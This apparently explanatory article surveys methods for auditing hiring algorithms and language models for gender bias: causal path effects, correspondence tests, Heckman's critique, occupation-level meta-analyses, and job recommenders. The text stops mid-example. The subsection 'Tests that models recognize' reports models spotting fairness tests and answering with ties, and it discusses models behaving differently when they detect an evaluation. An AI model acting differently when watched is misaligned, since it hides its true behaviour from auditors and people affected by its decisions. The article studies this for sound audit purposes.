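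Statisticians have proposed a substitute that replaces one of the two histories with a random draw from similar people. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, compared it with the original effects in 320 simulated settings. Depending on the scenario, the substitute and original effects differed in sign in 5% to 43% of settings, and the path with the larger effect differed in 15% to 56%. An auditor using the substitute could therefore blame the wrong path, or report that a path favors men when it favors women. The substitute and original effects match exactly in a linear model in which the effect of experience doesn't depend on breaks.

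### Deciding which paths are acceptable

Even when path effects are estimated correctly, someone must decide which are fair. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) describes an analysis of Berkeley that treats the direct path from gender to admission as unfair and the path through department as fair. By that classification, there is no unfair effect against women overall. But if some departments had discouraged women from applying, at least part of the 14 to 21 points lost through department would be unfair.

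Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, divide mediators into explaining variables, which can justify a gap, and proxies, which can't. They accept a path through several mediators if at least one is an explaining variable. This rule is too generous for years of experience. Suppose past employers rejected women because of their gender, leaving them with less experience. The path runs from gender through those rejections and experience to the score. Experience is a job-relevant qualification, so the rule would excuse the whole path, including the rejections.

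Experience can also carry both kinds of influence at once. If women have on average three fewer years of experience than men, and each year adds two points to a score, the path through experience lowers women's average score by six points. If discrimination by past employers accounts for one of those years, it accounts for two of the six points. To separate the two influences, an auditor would need to know which jobs the women had failed to get, which résumés don't list.

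In PopResume, too, years of experience reflect what women and men in the United States have accumulated, so if discrimination kept some women out of work, its effect counts as a difference in qualifications. Yu and colleagues describe their division as only one plausible choice. State of residence, which they treat as a proxy, could be a legitimate consideration for a job that requires someone nearby.

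### Changing the distribution instead

Natural effects depend on what experience a particular woman would have had as a man. **Interventional effects**, which are easier to estimate, measure how much the gap would shrink if women as a group had the same distribution of experience as men. In the first example, giving women men's experience would raise their shortlisting rate from 28% to 32%, closing four points of the ten-point gap.

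*Targeting Mediating Mechanisms of Social Disparities with an Interventional Effects Framework* (Didden, 2024) used a version of this method that starts from the observed gap and does not estimate the effect of gender itself, so it avoids the objection that gender is not a separable cause. This version also doesn't require the researcher to know how the mediators influence one another.

Her data covered 11,924 workers in western Germany in 2017. Women earned an average of €16.96 an hour and men €21.94. She considered ten mediators, including education, work experience, full-time employment, industry and leadership positions, and estimated how much various changes would reduce the gap in log hourly wages.

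| Change | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|
| Women get men's job characteristics and experience, given age and education | 71.2% |
| Women get men's work experience only, given age and education | 26.5% |
| Both sexes get the whole sample's distribution of all ten mediators | 85.6% |
| Both sexes get the whole sample's share of full-time work only | 29.8% |

Moving both sexes to a common distribution reduces the wage gap by 85.6%, more than changing only women does, but about 59% of that reduction comes from men's wages falling rather than women's rising. For full-time work, the share is 90%. Only 40% of the women worked full time, compared with 90% of the men, yet moving women toward the average barely raised their pay, while moving men toward it lowered theirs by more. Didden suggests that employers may see part-time work by a man as a sign of weak commitment.

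These estimates are still valid only if no unmeasured factor influences both the mediators and pay, and if the data contain comparable women and men. They also can't show which differences are fair. Didden suggests that the large role of work experience may reflect a penalty for career interruptions, such as those for raising children. The 26.5% figure would be the same whether women chose those interruptions freely or had no alternative.

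An interventional effect can even be nonzero when the path it measures affects nobody, a problem Didden credits the statistician Caleb Miles with identifying. Suppose half of all women and half of all men work in jobs that reward experience, and both sexes in those jobs average 10 years. The rest work in jobs where pay ignores experience, and there men average 15 years and women 5. No woman earns less because of a difference in experience. But men overall average 12.5 years, so if a researcher assigns every woman the experience of a man drawn at random, women in the first kind of job will gain experience on average and their estimated pay will rise. The researcher can prevent this by drawing only from men in the same kind of job, which means holding the kind of job constant.

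## What does a test that changes only the applicant's gender leave out?

In a correspondence test, an auditor submits the same application under a woman's name and a man's name. Unlike splitting a gap by path, this doesn't require assuming that nothing hidden influences both the mediator and the outcome. Researchers often call such studies the "gold standard" for measuring discrimination, according to *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), which applied the method to language models in 70 kinds of hypothetical decisions. But because the résumé stays the same, the test can't show how a system treats the differences between women's and men's real résumés.

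### What the experiment measures

In an employer's records, an applicant's gender influences both the name and the work history on the application. Gender therefore confounds the effect of the name. If applications with women's names do worse, the reason may be the name or the history. An auditor can remove this confounding by assigning names to résumés at random, which makes the résumés with women's names as good, on average, as those with men's.

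Language models allow an even closer match because a model that keeps no memory between requests can evaluate every résumé under both names, while a human recruiter might notice the duplicate. Only pairs that get different decisions contribute to the gap. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* also ran its test for race, with 24,024 pairs of résumés per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, recommended calling back only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

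Even in a test designed to change only the name, researchers can easily end up comparing names on different résumés. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five language models applications that differed only in the name, then repeated part of the test with reworded instructions. The new wording seemed to reverse the racial gap, but in the repeated subset, the Black names were on résumés that the models already rated lower, at 2.96 out of 5 on average against 3.39. When the researchers compared names on the same résumés, an apparent effect of 0.32 points shrank to 0.01.

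A test that keeps the match measures c, the direct effect in the earlier equations. It omits ab, the effect through a job characteristic, because the auditor changes only the applicant's name.

The earlier screener that penalized career breaks shortlisted 38% of the men and 32% of the women because more of the women had taken breaks. If the auditor submits every application from that pool under both a man's name and a woman's name, each pair gets the same decision and the test finds no gap. This correctly measures the effect of changing gender alone, but it leaves out the six-point gap between the men and women in the pool.

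The direct effect can also depend on which résumés the auditor submits. Suppose a different screener ignores names unless the résumé shows a career break. Among résumés with a break, it shortlists 20% of those with men's names and 10% of those with women's names. An auditor who invents résumés with unbroken careers will find no gap. With real résumés from the women in the pool, 40% of whom have had a break, the gap is four percentage points. With résumés from the men, 10% of whom have had one, it is one point. Randomly assigning names makes each figure correct for the résumés used, but the auditor still has to choose which résumés to use.

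### Heckman's criticism

James Heckman, who criticized Ayres's approach to controls, also questioned what tests with matched applicants can show. In 1993, he and Peter Siegelman, who had run the car dealership tests with Ayres, pointed out that a gap can appear when employers' judgments of one group vary more, even if they think equally well of both groups on average.

Suppose recruiters call back every applicant they rate above 70. Their ratings of a modest résumé average 60 under either name, but the standard deviation is 10 for women and 20 for men. A strong résumé adds 20 points for everyone. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, these are the callback rates:

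| Résumé | Average rating | Women called back | Men called back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 60 | 16% | 31% |
| Strong | 80 | 84% | 69% |

An auditor who sends only modest résumés will conclude that recruiters favor men, because the average applicant is below the cutoff and men's wider spread puts more of them above it. If the auditor sends only strong résumés, the average applicant is above the cutoff, so the same spread puts more men below it and the auditor will conclude that recruiters favor women.

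The economist David Neumark proposed a solution in 2012, which is to send résumés of different quality and use the change in callbacks to estimate the spread. In the example,

callback rate = Φ((average rating − cutoff) / standard deviation)

where Φ converts a distance from the cutoff, measured in standard deviations, into a share of applicants. Working backward from the callback rates, the auditor finds that the better résumé moved women from 1 standard deviation below the cutoff to 1 above it, and men from 0.5 below to 0.5 above. The same improvement moved women twice as far, so the spread for men must be twice as large. After allowing for that, the auditor finds no difference in the average ratings.

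This works only if recruiters value the improvement equally for women and men. If they gave women less credit for, say, a professional certificate, the auditor would mistake this for a wider spread in the women's ratings. An auditor who varies several qualifications can partly check the assumption, because if it holds, each qualification should give the same ratio of the women's spread to the men's.

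The gaps in the table are still real under Heckman's argument. A woman with a modest résumé does lose callbacks because of her name, whatever the recruiter's reason. But a gap found with résumés of one quality may not hold for stronger or weaker ones, and it doesn't measure how much less employers value women.

Auditors of software can often avoid the problem because they can read the scores directly. They can compare the averages and spreads of women's and men's scores and calculate the outcome at any cutoff. When auditors have only yes-or-no decisions, the overall callback rate matters more. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo recommended a callback for 91% of applicants, so most were probably far enough above its cutoff that a slightly lower assessment would not have changed the decision.

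Heckman also objected that applicants don't choose employers at random. Women may avoid firms that treat them badly, in which case a test that samples all employers overstates what women lose. Avoiding such firms is harder if many employers use the same screening model, and harder still if applicants don't know which model an employer uses.

### Teachers' applications under different names

Many tests of language models use invented résumés, but Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) started with real applications in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*. According to an earlier draft of the study, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, the researchers obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview. Women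 made up 67% of these applicants.

Each model received a job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview. It summarized the candidate, then rated their experience, professionalism and fit from 1 to 5, and finally rated whether to hire them on the same scale. As far as the researchers know, the district doesn't use software to evaluate applicants, so the study tested what a language model would do in that role.

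The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups:

1. They removed the applicant's name, title, college and third-person pronouns, along with details such as having a husband or being a mother.
2. They added a first and last name that strongly signaled the intended gender and race, chosen from twenty pairs per group in North Carolina's voter records, and matched the title and pronouns to the gender.
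3. They picked a college at random from three Texas universities of similar standing.
4. They asked the models to state each applicant's gender and race, to check that the signals had worked. Agreement exceeded 90% in most cases, though some of the weaker models often failed to answer.

The models rated the women's versions moderately higher than the men's. In the supplemental material to the 2025 article, which covers eleven models available in July 2024, these differences in ratings correspond to differences of a few percentage points in hiring rates. The gaps were largest at the highest cutoffs, so an employer that interviewed only candidates with the top rating would have seen a larger effect than one that rejected only those with the lowest ratings.

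With GPT-3.5, women also came out ahead when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, or told the model to follow the EEOC's guidelines. The researchers suspect the lead comes from the later stages of training, when developers try to correct biases, but they didn't test this.

The researchers also calculated ordinary impact ratios for the applications as submitted. Almost all the models had ratios that could raise concerns under the four-fifths rule for at least one cutoff, though the estimates were imprecise. GPT-3.5 gave the top rating to women more often than to men, but the two groups were close to parity at lower cutoffs. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model favored women or the women were better candidates.

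Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender from the applications changed the impact ratios little. A simple statistical model could still predict an applicant's gender about as well as before from what was left, such as past jobs and the way people spoke in their interviews. The raw gaps therefore came largely from the content of the applications, which a correspondence test holds fixed. Some of that content is surely a good reason to rate one teacher above another, but swapping names can't show how much.

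Making the name swap convincing also meant that the test could not detect some possible forms of discrimination. If the researchers had put a man's name on an application that mentioned a husband, they would have changed the applicant's apparent sexual orientation as well as gender. Removing such details avoids this problem, but a model that marked down mothers or graduates of women's colleges would then pass the test. Gaebler and colleagues describe the correspondence test as typically a conservative measure of disparate impact.

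### Tests that models recognize

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used twelve base profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and put forty names on each profile. Their main comparisons were between racial groups. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant difference in any of the 36 they had planned.

In one part of the study, models had to rank four copies of the same profile under names from different racial groups, and they always declared a tie. When asked afterward about the purpose of the request, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also declared ties when the copies differed only in a detail such as a hobby. The ties therefore aren't evidence that the models were hiding a preference, but a test that always ends in a tie can't reveal a preference either.

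The researchers therefore also ranked candidates whose profiles differed in quality, rotating the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at every level. Only 2% of the models' answers then described the request as a fairness test. Auditors have a second reason to vary the quality of the applications, because Neumark's method requires it.

An audit's results may not apply if the employer's model is given candidates in a different format, such as one at a time instead of side by side. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes a study in which models choosing between a woman and a man picked the woman more often, but their ratings were closer to equal when they rated one résumé at a time. The order of candidates can also matter. In one set of rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by about 0.11 places, at least as much as any racial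 difference. An auditor should use the same format as the employer and, if the model compares candidates side by side, swap their order as well as their names.

### Differences in wording

A correspondence test starts with a finished résumé. But many applicants now ask a language model to write theirs, and the model may write differently for a woman than for a man. Gender can then affect the hiring decision through the résumé's wording. A test that changes only the name misses this effect because both versions of the application contain the same words.

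Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan studied the writing and scoring stages separately in *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. The registered plan (Elass, 2024, in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*) has three conditions: the model is told that the job seeker is a woman, that the job seeker is a man, or nothing about gender. The same models or other ones then screen the output.

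In the main experiment described in Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers assigned gender at random in the instructions to the model. After they removed direct references to gender from the résumés, a classifier could still identify the assigned gender 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing if there were equal numbers of women and men.

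The teachers' applications also revealed gender after redaction, but real women and men had written them about real careers. The Bocconi résumés described invented people. Apart from chance, every difference between the women's and men's résumés came from how the writing model responded to the applicant's gender, so an employer couldn't attribute it to what the women and men had done.

Here is an invented example of what this can do to an audit. A screening model gives these average scores to résumés that a writing tool produced from identical career histories:

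| | Man's name | Woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a man | 80 | 81 |
| Written for a woman | 77 | 78 |

An auditor who swaps only the name on a résumé finds that women score one point higher than men. But when applicants use the writing tool, a man gets a résumé written for a man and scores 80, while a woman with the same history gets one written for a woman and scores 78. If the employer hides names and the model then scores everyone as it scored men, the gap grows to three points. To measure the whole effect of gender, the auditor has to change it before the tool writes the résumé, then compare the final scores. That difference includes both the direct effect and the effect through wording, which the auditor can separate by scoring all four combinations of name and wording.

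The 81% figure doesn't measure how much gender affects screening through wording. A classifier trained to find traces of gender may detect phrases that a screener ignores. Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported in a summary of an earlier version of the work that bias against women increased when models both wrote and screened the applications. In the published results, however, the average gap in screening scores was close to zero, because disadvantages for women in some occupations offset advantages in others.

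The individual gaps were modest. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, reports in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the average gap in recommended pay was 1.6%, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a female candidate's chance of getting past the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower. Instructing the models to be neutral had almost no effect, while instructing them to favor women changed scores by more than 20%.

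The size of the writing effect depends partly on how much information the applicant gives the tool. Given few details, a writing model has to make up a career, and it may give women and men different qualifications as well as describe them differently. Bot Mutiny reports that some differences in the generated résumés shrank when the researchers supplied more detail about education and experience. A woman who supplies her full work history and corrects the draft should therefore lose less than the main experiment suggests, though the added detail did not remove every difference in the later assessments.

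Stating that the candidate was a woman didn't always produce the same pattern as giving her a woman's name. Ordinary correspondence tests usually rely on names alone, so an auditor who finds that names have no effect can't assume that a direct statement of gender would have no effect either.

To measure how its screener responds to a name, an employer can hold the résumé's wording fixed, as it can with past jobs, because the applicant settled on the wording before the screener received it. But if the screener rewards a writing style that is unrelated to the job, Ayres's rule would still count the resulting gap between women and men against the screener. A platform that offers both résumé writing and candidate screening is responsible for both stages, so an audit of its service should let the wording vary.

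### Holding the job constant instead

Some audits vary the employer and keep the job the same. This is useful for auditing how advertising platforms choose who sees a vacancy, because there is no application on which to change the name.

An earlier study found that Facebook showed ads for some jobs, such as lumberjack and taxi driver, to audiences skewed by gender or race even when the advertiser targeted a balanced audience. A platform could reply that more men than women are qualified to be lumberjacks. That reply matters because US law allows an advertiser to prefer people with qualifications that a job really requires.

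For their 2021 paper *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann ran job ads in pairs. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, a pizza chain, and Instacart, a grocery delivery service. The jobs have similar requirements, but most Domino's drivers are men and most Instacart drivers are women. The other pairs were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealership and a jewelry store. In each pair, the first company had a higher share of men in its workforce.

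The researchers ran both ads in each pair at the same time and aimed them at the same audience. Both ads should therefore have been affected in much the same way if more men than women were online that day, or if other advertisers were bidding more to reach women. Suppose women are 40% of the people who see the Domino's ad and 55% of those who see the Instacart ad. A shortage of qualified women can't explain that difference of 15 percentage points, because the two jobs have the same requirements, though it might explain a low share for both.

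On Facebook, the researchers found statistically significant differences in the same direction as those in the existing workforces, and concluded that qualifications couldn't justify them. They found no such skew on LinkedIn. These results describe the platforms as they were in 2021, but the method needs no special access. The researchers registered as ordinary advertisers, used real job openings, and relied on the statistics the platforms gave them.

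In 2024, the same three researchers adapted the design to education. They paired ads for public universities with ads for for-profit colleges, which have historically enrolled a large share of Black students. Meta, which owns Facebook, delivered the for-profit college ads to a larger share of Black users.

Unlike a name swap, a paired-ad audit includes the differences between real women and men, because the platform chooses among its actual users based on the data it has about them. The pairing removes only what affects both ads equally, which includes differences in qualifications but can also include discrimination. If a platform associated driving with men and therefore showed both delivery ads to an audience that was 30% women, the audit would find no difference between the ads.

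A difference between the ads also has more than one possible explanation. The platform may have learned from past data that Domino's employs men, or women may be more likely to click on an ad from Instacart. The researchers recognized that an advertiser can cause such a skew by asking the platform to find people likely to click or apply, and that legal responsibility may then be unclear. Equal job requirements rule out qualifications as the explanation, but not differences in what women and men want.

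## Why do results differ from one occupation to another?

In the tests on teachers' applications, language models rated women slightly above men, while the Bocconi study found women at a disadvantage in occupations where few women work. Both results can be right, because the effect of an applicant's gender may depend on the job.

### Mediators and moderators

In an employer's records, occupation is a mediator, because gender influences which jobs people hold and apply for. In a correspondence test, the auditor chooses the vacancy and assigns the names at random, so the name can't influence the vacancy and none of the gender effect passes through occupation. But recruiters may respond to a woman's name differently when hiring a nurse than when hiring an engineer. Occupation would then be a **moderator**, a variable that changes the size or sign of an effect.

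The equation used earlier needs one more term:

Y = cG + bM + dGM + e

Let M be 1 for a nursing vacancy and 0 for an engineering vacancy. The effect of a woman's name is then c for engineers and c + d for nurses. The earlier version left out d, so it treated the effect as the same in every job.

Suppose a test produces these callback rates:

| Vacancy | Men | Women | Effect of a woman's name |
|---|---|---|---|
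| Engineer | 20% | 16% | −4 points |
| Nurse | 20% | 26% | +6 points |

If the auditor sends half of the applications to engineering vacancies and half to nursing vacancies, women are one point ahead on average. If 80% go to engineering vacancies, women are two points behind, and if 80% go to nursing vacancies, they are four points ahead. The auditor assigned names at random in every case, so each average is correct for its mix of jobs.

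The right weights depend on what the auditor wants to know. An employer with nine engineering vacancies for every nursing vacancy should weight the effects nine to one, which puts women three points behind. The auditor could instead weight each occupation by the number of women who apply, to estimate how recruiters' responses affect women in general. In practice, the weights often depend on where researchers found enough vacancies to test. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, usually gives more weight to more precise estimates, so an occupation can count for more just because researchers sent more applications for jobs in it.

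### Fifty-seven hiring experiments

Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, reanalyzed 57 experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications and randomized the applicant's gender. Women had the higher callback rate in 37 of the experiments and men in the other 20. On average, women's rate was 1.2 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.4. Galos and Coppock attach little importance to this average because its sign depends on which jobs researchers happened to choose.

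They therefore split the experiments up by occupation:

1. They calculated the callback gap separately for each occupation in each experiment, which gave 298 estimates.
2. They looked up the share of workers in that occupation who were women, in the same country and year where possible, using data from the International Labour Organization.
3. They fitted a straight line to the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

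The result was

women's lead in percentage points = −3.02 + 8.15 × share of women in the occupation

The slope of 8.15 has a standard error of 1.50. The line predicts that women trail by three points in an occupation with no women and lead by five in one with only women. The predicted gap is zero where women make up about 37% of the workforce. The experiments differed in their résumés and methods, but the slope stays between 7.5 and 8.7 when the model allows for average differences between countries, years or experiments.

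Few experiments could have found this pattern alone. The *Supplementary Materials for Gender composition predicts gender bias* (2023) show that 16 of the 57 experiments covered a single occupation or had results that the researchers couldn't break down by occupation. Another 37 covered at least three occupations, but only seven of those had a statistically significant slope. For *Gender discrimination in hiring* (2021), Ahmed, Granberg and Khanna sent more than 3,200 applications for jobs in 15 occupations in Sweden. Women's positive response rate was almost five points higher overall, because of female-dominated occupations, where men were about half as likely as women to get a positive response. That experiment's slope is 29, with a standard error of 7.6. Another Swedish experiment, with more applications but only ten occupations, has a slope of 1 and a standard error of 6.7.

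Park and Oh (2025) argue in *Getting a Foot in the Door* that combining countries with different labor markets and policies makes it hard to isolate the role of occupation, so they analyzed only US experiments (37 audits with 243,202 applications). They found no significant gender gap overall, but an occupation's gender mix still predicted the bias, so the pattern doesn't seem to result from mixing countries.

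The differences between occupations may have changed over time. A meta-analysis by Schaerer and colleagues covers 85 studies over 44 years, according to Stewart-Williams, who took part in a related forecasting survey. PsyPost's *Anti-women bias in job application outcomes has declined over time* reports that discrimination against women in male-dominated jobs fell over the period, while discrimination against men in female-dominated jobs persisted. A line fitted to several decades of experiments may therefore overstate the penalty women now face in male-dominated work.

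Galos and Coppock don't claim that an occupation's gender mix causes the bias. If employers think women make poor truck drivers, that belief can explain both why few women drive trucks and why women who apply get fewer callbacks. A quota that brought in more women might then not change the belief or the callback gap.

They also argue that the two biases don't cancel out, because male-dominated occupations tend to pay more. They wanted to check directly whether women did worse in better-paid occupations, but they didn't have the wage data.

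### Language models and 177 occupations

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had wage data in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They tested 29 language models on 177 occupations that make up nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 résumés with education, experience and skills that matched the job requirements in a US government database. They made eight versions of each résumé, with a section stating whether the candidate was male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not.

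The researchers then drew 400 pairs of résumés per occupation. The two résumés in a pair always came from different candidates, and the model had to choose one. The researchers used the resulting 70,800 choices per model to separate the effect of stated gender from the effects of qualifications, race and disability.

Twenty of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them further to follow instructions and fit human preferences. All 20 favored women, choosing them on average 13% more often than otherwise identical men, or about 53 women for every 47 men. The researchers cite a meta-analysis of correspondence experiments in which human employers called women back at a 4% higher rate than men.

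The 13% and 4% figures are not quite comparable. When a model must choose one of two candidates, each extra choice of a woman is also one fewer choice of a man, so changing three decisions in 100 turns an even split into a ratio of 53 to 47. An employer can call back both applicants or neither, so the ratio of callbacks also depends on the share of applicants it calls back. Suppose being a woman raises the odds of a callback by 13%. An employer that calls back 15% of men will then call back 16.6% of women, which is 11% more, while one that calls back 91% of men will call back 92% of women, which is only 1% more. Part of the difference between language models and human employers may therefore come from the format of the test.

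Women's advantage also grew with the occupation's wage. Calculated from the published coefficients, the advantage was about 15% in occupations with a log wage one standard deviation above the study's average, and about 10% in those one standard deviation below. The experiments on human employers would suggest the opposite pattern, since men dominate many well-paid occupations.

The nine models without instruction tuning behaved more like human employers. Their preference for women averaged only about 3%, rising from roughly zero in the most male-dominated occupation to 5% in the most female-dominated one. For the instruction-tuned models, the preference was 11% in the most male-dominated occupation and 15% in the most female-dominated one, a difference that is not statistically significant. Instruction tuning seems to have raised women's chances by a similar amount whatever the occupation's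 gender mix.

These averages give every occupation the same weight, because each one contributed 400 pairs regardless of how many people work in it. Among the instruction-tuned models, women's advantage was slightly larger in occupations that employ more people, so weighting by employment might raise the 13% figure a little, though this pattern could be due to chance.

### Why audits of language models disagree

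In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) found a pattern much closer to the human one. They gave six small open models 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government portal. For each one, the model had to choose which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", should get the interview. Women did worse in male-dominated fields such as construction and better in fields such as personal care.

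The models chose the woman for between 1.4% and 87.3% of advertisements, depending on the model. To compare them, the researchers adjusted each model so that it chose women half the time. Most models then chose women for lower-paid jobs than men, with a pay difference of about 9% to 57%. One model chose women for better-paid jobs.

The choice of models can't fully explain why the Indian study disagrees with Wang and colleagues, because both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Wang and colleagues found that both models favored women. In the Indian study, before any adjustment, Llama chose women for 41% of advertisements and Qwen for 17%. Both studies also stated gender outright and forced a choice between two candidates, so those features can't explain the difference either.

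The results more likely differ because the models had different information about the candidates. Wang and colleagues' candidates had different qualifications, so gender mattered mainly when the choice was close. Mr. X and Ms. X had no résumés, so the model could distinguish them only by title and order of appearance. A forced choice between otherwise identical candidates can make a small preference look large. Suppose a model adds one point to every woman's score. If the candidates are otherwise identical, the woman always wins. If their scores would otherwise differ by anything from −10 to +10 points, with every difference equally likely, she wins 55% of the time.

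A model's apparent gender preference can also come from the order in which the options are listed. Ministral, another model in the Indian study, chose women for 1.4% of advertisements, but for 99.9% when the researchers reversed the order of "Mr." and "Ms." in the instructions. Llama's figure stayed at 41%, so Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used that model for most of their detailed analysis.

The job descriptions also differed. In the Indian study, individual words in the advertisements explained about half of the variation in Llama's probability of choosing the woman. Around 2% of the advertisements explicitly stated a preference for a man or a woman, and Llama usually chose accordingly. Wang and colleagues took their job requirements from the government database and had a language model rewrite them in professional language, which probably left fewer hints about the kind of person the employer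 expected. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which reviews earlier audits, also suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on the wording of job descriptions.

The two studies also sampled different jobs. The Indian advertisements were mostly for service jobs, and occupations advertised more often had more weight. These differences could change the overall average, but they can't explain why women did badly in male-dominated occupations in one study and well in the other.

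Other audits indicated gender through names instead of stating it, and had models judge candidates one at a time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, where models answered yes or no to each résumé, ten of the twelve newer models favored women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points. *FAIRE* (2025) asked models to score résumés and found small differences that favored women in some professions and men in others. One of its models, Llama 3.3 70B, showed little difference when the researchers changed only the name, although it favored women when Wang and colleagues made it choose between candidates.

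That contrast could come from how gender is signaled or from the task. A model may miss or ignore a first name but respond to a line that reads "female". A model that scores candidates can also give both the same score, while one that chooses between them has to pick one. To separate these explanations, an auditor could run four tests on the same résumés and vacancies, combining each signal (a name or a statement) with each task (scoring or choosing).

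### Comparing gaps between occupations

It can be hard to tell why the gender gap differs between occupations, even when one study covers many of them with a single method. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from invented college graduates to 9,220 US job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. Each advertisement received four résumés with randomly assigned names and qualifications. The table compares White women's callback rates with White men's.

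| Type of job | Gap in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Management | −3.3 | 1.3 |
| Business and finance | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Sales | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| Office and administration | +0.5 | 0.8 |

Only the gap in management is statistically significant. Management jobs received about a tenth of the applications, so they barely affect the overall average.

Each of these gaps is an estimate of the causal effect of having a woman's name on a résumé. The researchers assigned the names at random and compared applicants to the same advertisement, so the employer, the pay and the competition were the same. But they did not randomize the occupation. Management jobs also differ from office jobs in pay, in the firms that offer them and in how those firms select people, and any of these differences could explain the larger gap.

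Suppose large firms call back women four percentage points less often than men for every kind of job, and small firms treat them equally. If large firms post 80% of the management advertisements and 20% of the office ones, the gap will be 3.2 points in management and 0.8 in office work. Both figures correctly estimate the effect of a woman's name, even though the kind of work has no influence on how any firm treats women. Comparing applicants within each advertisement doesn't solve this problem, because it only removes whatever makes a job harder for everyone to get, and large firms' jobs are harder for women in particular.

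Braun and colleagues suspect that discrimination is greater where employers rely on subjective judgment, as they often do when choosing managers, than where they can check applicants against clear criteria. They tested this using the randomly assigned qualifications. In jobs with clearer criteria, a sales internship narrowed the gap between White men and the other applicants (White women, and Black and Hispanic applicants of both sexes) by 4.1 percentage points. In jobs that depended more on judgment, it barely changed the gap. The internship's effect within each group of jobs is causal, but the groups may differ in other ways, so the contrast between them is again only observational.

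Comparisons between occupations also rest on less data than one would expect from the number of applications, because a few of the study's 175 occupations account for most of the advertisements. In one of the main comparisons, the researchers calculate that the data provide only as much information as about 11 equally informative occupations would. A test that allows for this gives a p-value of 0.15, so the pattern could plausibly be due to chance.

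Braun and colleagues found no sign that the gaps depended on an occupation's mix of race and gender, which seems to contradict Galos and Coppock. But they sampled only six categories of entry-level jobs for graduates, which leaves out most of the heavily male-dominated trades. Most single experiments are also too small to detect the pattern.

An auditor of a language model can avoid some of these problems by editing the vacancy as well as the résumé. For example, they could take one advertisement, state a salary of $40,000 in half of the tests and $90,000 in the other half, and submit the same résumés under women's and men's names. Any difference in the gender gap between the two salaries, beyond chance, would be an effect of the stated salary. Wang and colleagues didn't randomize pay. Well-paid occupations also tend to require more education and different skills, so their models may have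 been responding to those requirements rather than to the wage.

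## Should job seekers' stated preferences be held constant?

People who register with a public employment service usually state the lowest pay they would accept, the hours they want and how far they are willing to travel. A job recommender can use these answers to choose vacancies for them. If women ask for less money and shorter hours than men, the recommender will tend to show them worse-paid jobs. An auditor who holds the answers constant treats that part of the pay gap as the job seekers' own choice, although discrimination may have shaped the answers.

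### A recommender trained on French hires

A French audit shows how much this decision matters. *Fairness in job recommendations* (Bied, Gaillac and colleagues, 2023) examined MUSE, a job recommender their team had developed with the French public employment service. The service was not using MUSE to send recommendations at the time.

The data covered 1.2 million job seekers and 2.2 million advertisements in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region between 2019 and mid-2022. The researchers trained MUSE on 241,715 hires and tested it on another 44,277. For each job seeker, MUSE selects 1,000 advertisements and ranks them by how likely a hire is. Its inputs do not include the job seeker's gender. The audit examined MUSE's top-ranked advertisement for each of the 358,682 people registered in one week of 2022.

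The researchers held constant what they call search fundamentals, which include both preferences and qualifications:

- **Preferences:** lowest acceptable hourly wage, full-time or part-time work, occupation and sector, contract type, longest acceptable commute, and maximum and minimum weekly hours.
- **Qualifications:** years of experience, qualification level, vocational training, skills, driving licenses, languages, means of transport and administrative department.

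MUSE also uses inputs that the researchers did not hold constant, such as number of children, past spells of unemployment, résumé text and exact place of residence. A gender-blind model shows no gap when all its inputs are held constant, so any true gap that remains after the controls must come through these other inputs.

### Explained and unexplained gaps

Economists often divide a pay gap into explained and unexplained parts with a method called the Oaxaca decomposition. It starts by fitting separate equations for women and men. Suppose the only control is the lowest hourly wage a person would accept, which averages €14 for men and €13 for women, and the equations are

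men's recommended wage = 5 + 0.6 × lowest acceptable wage

women's recommended wage = 6.1 + 0.5 × lowest acceptable wage

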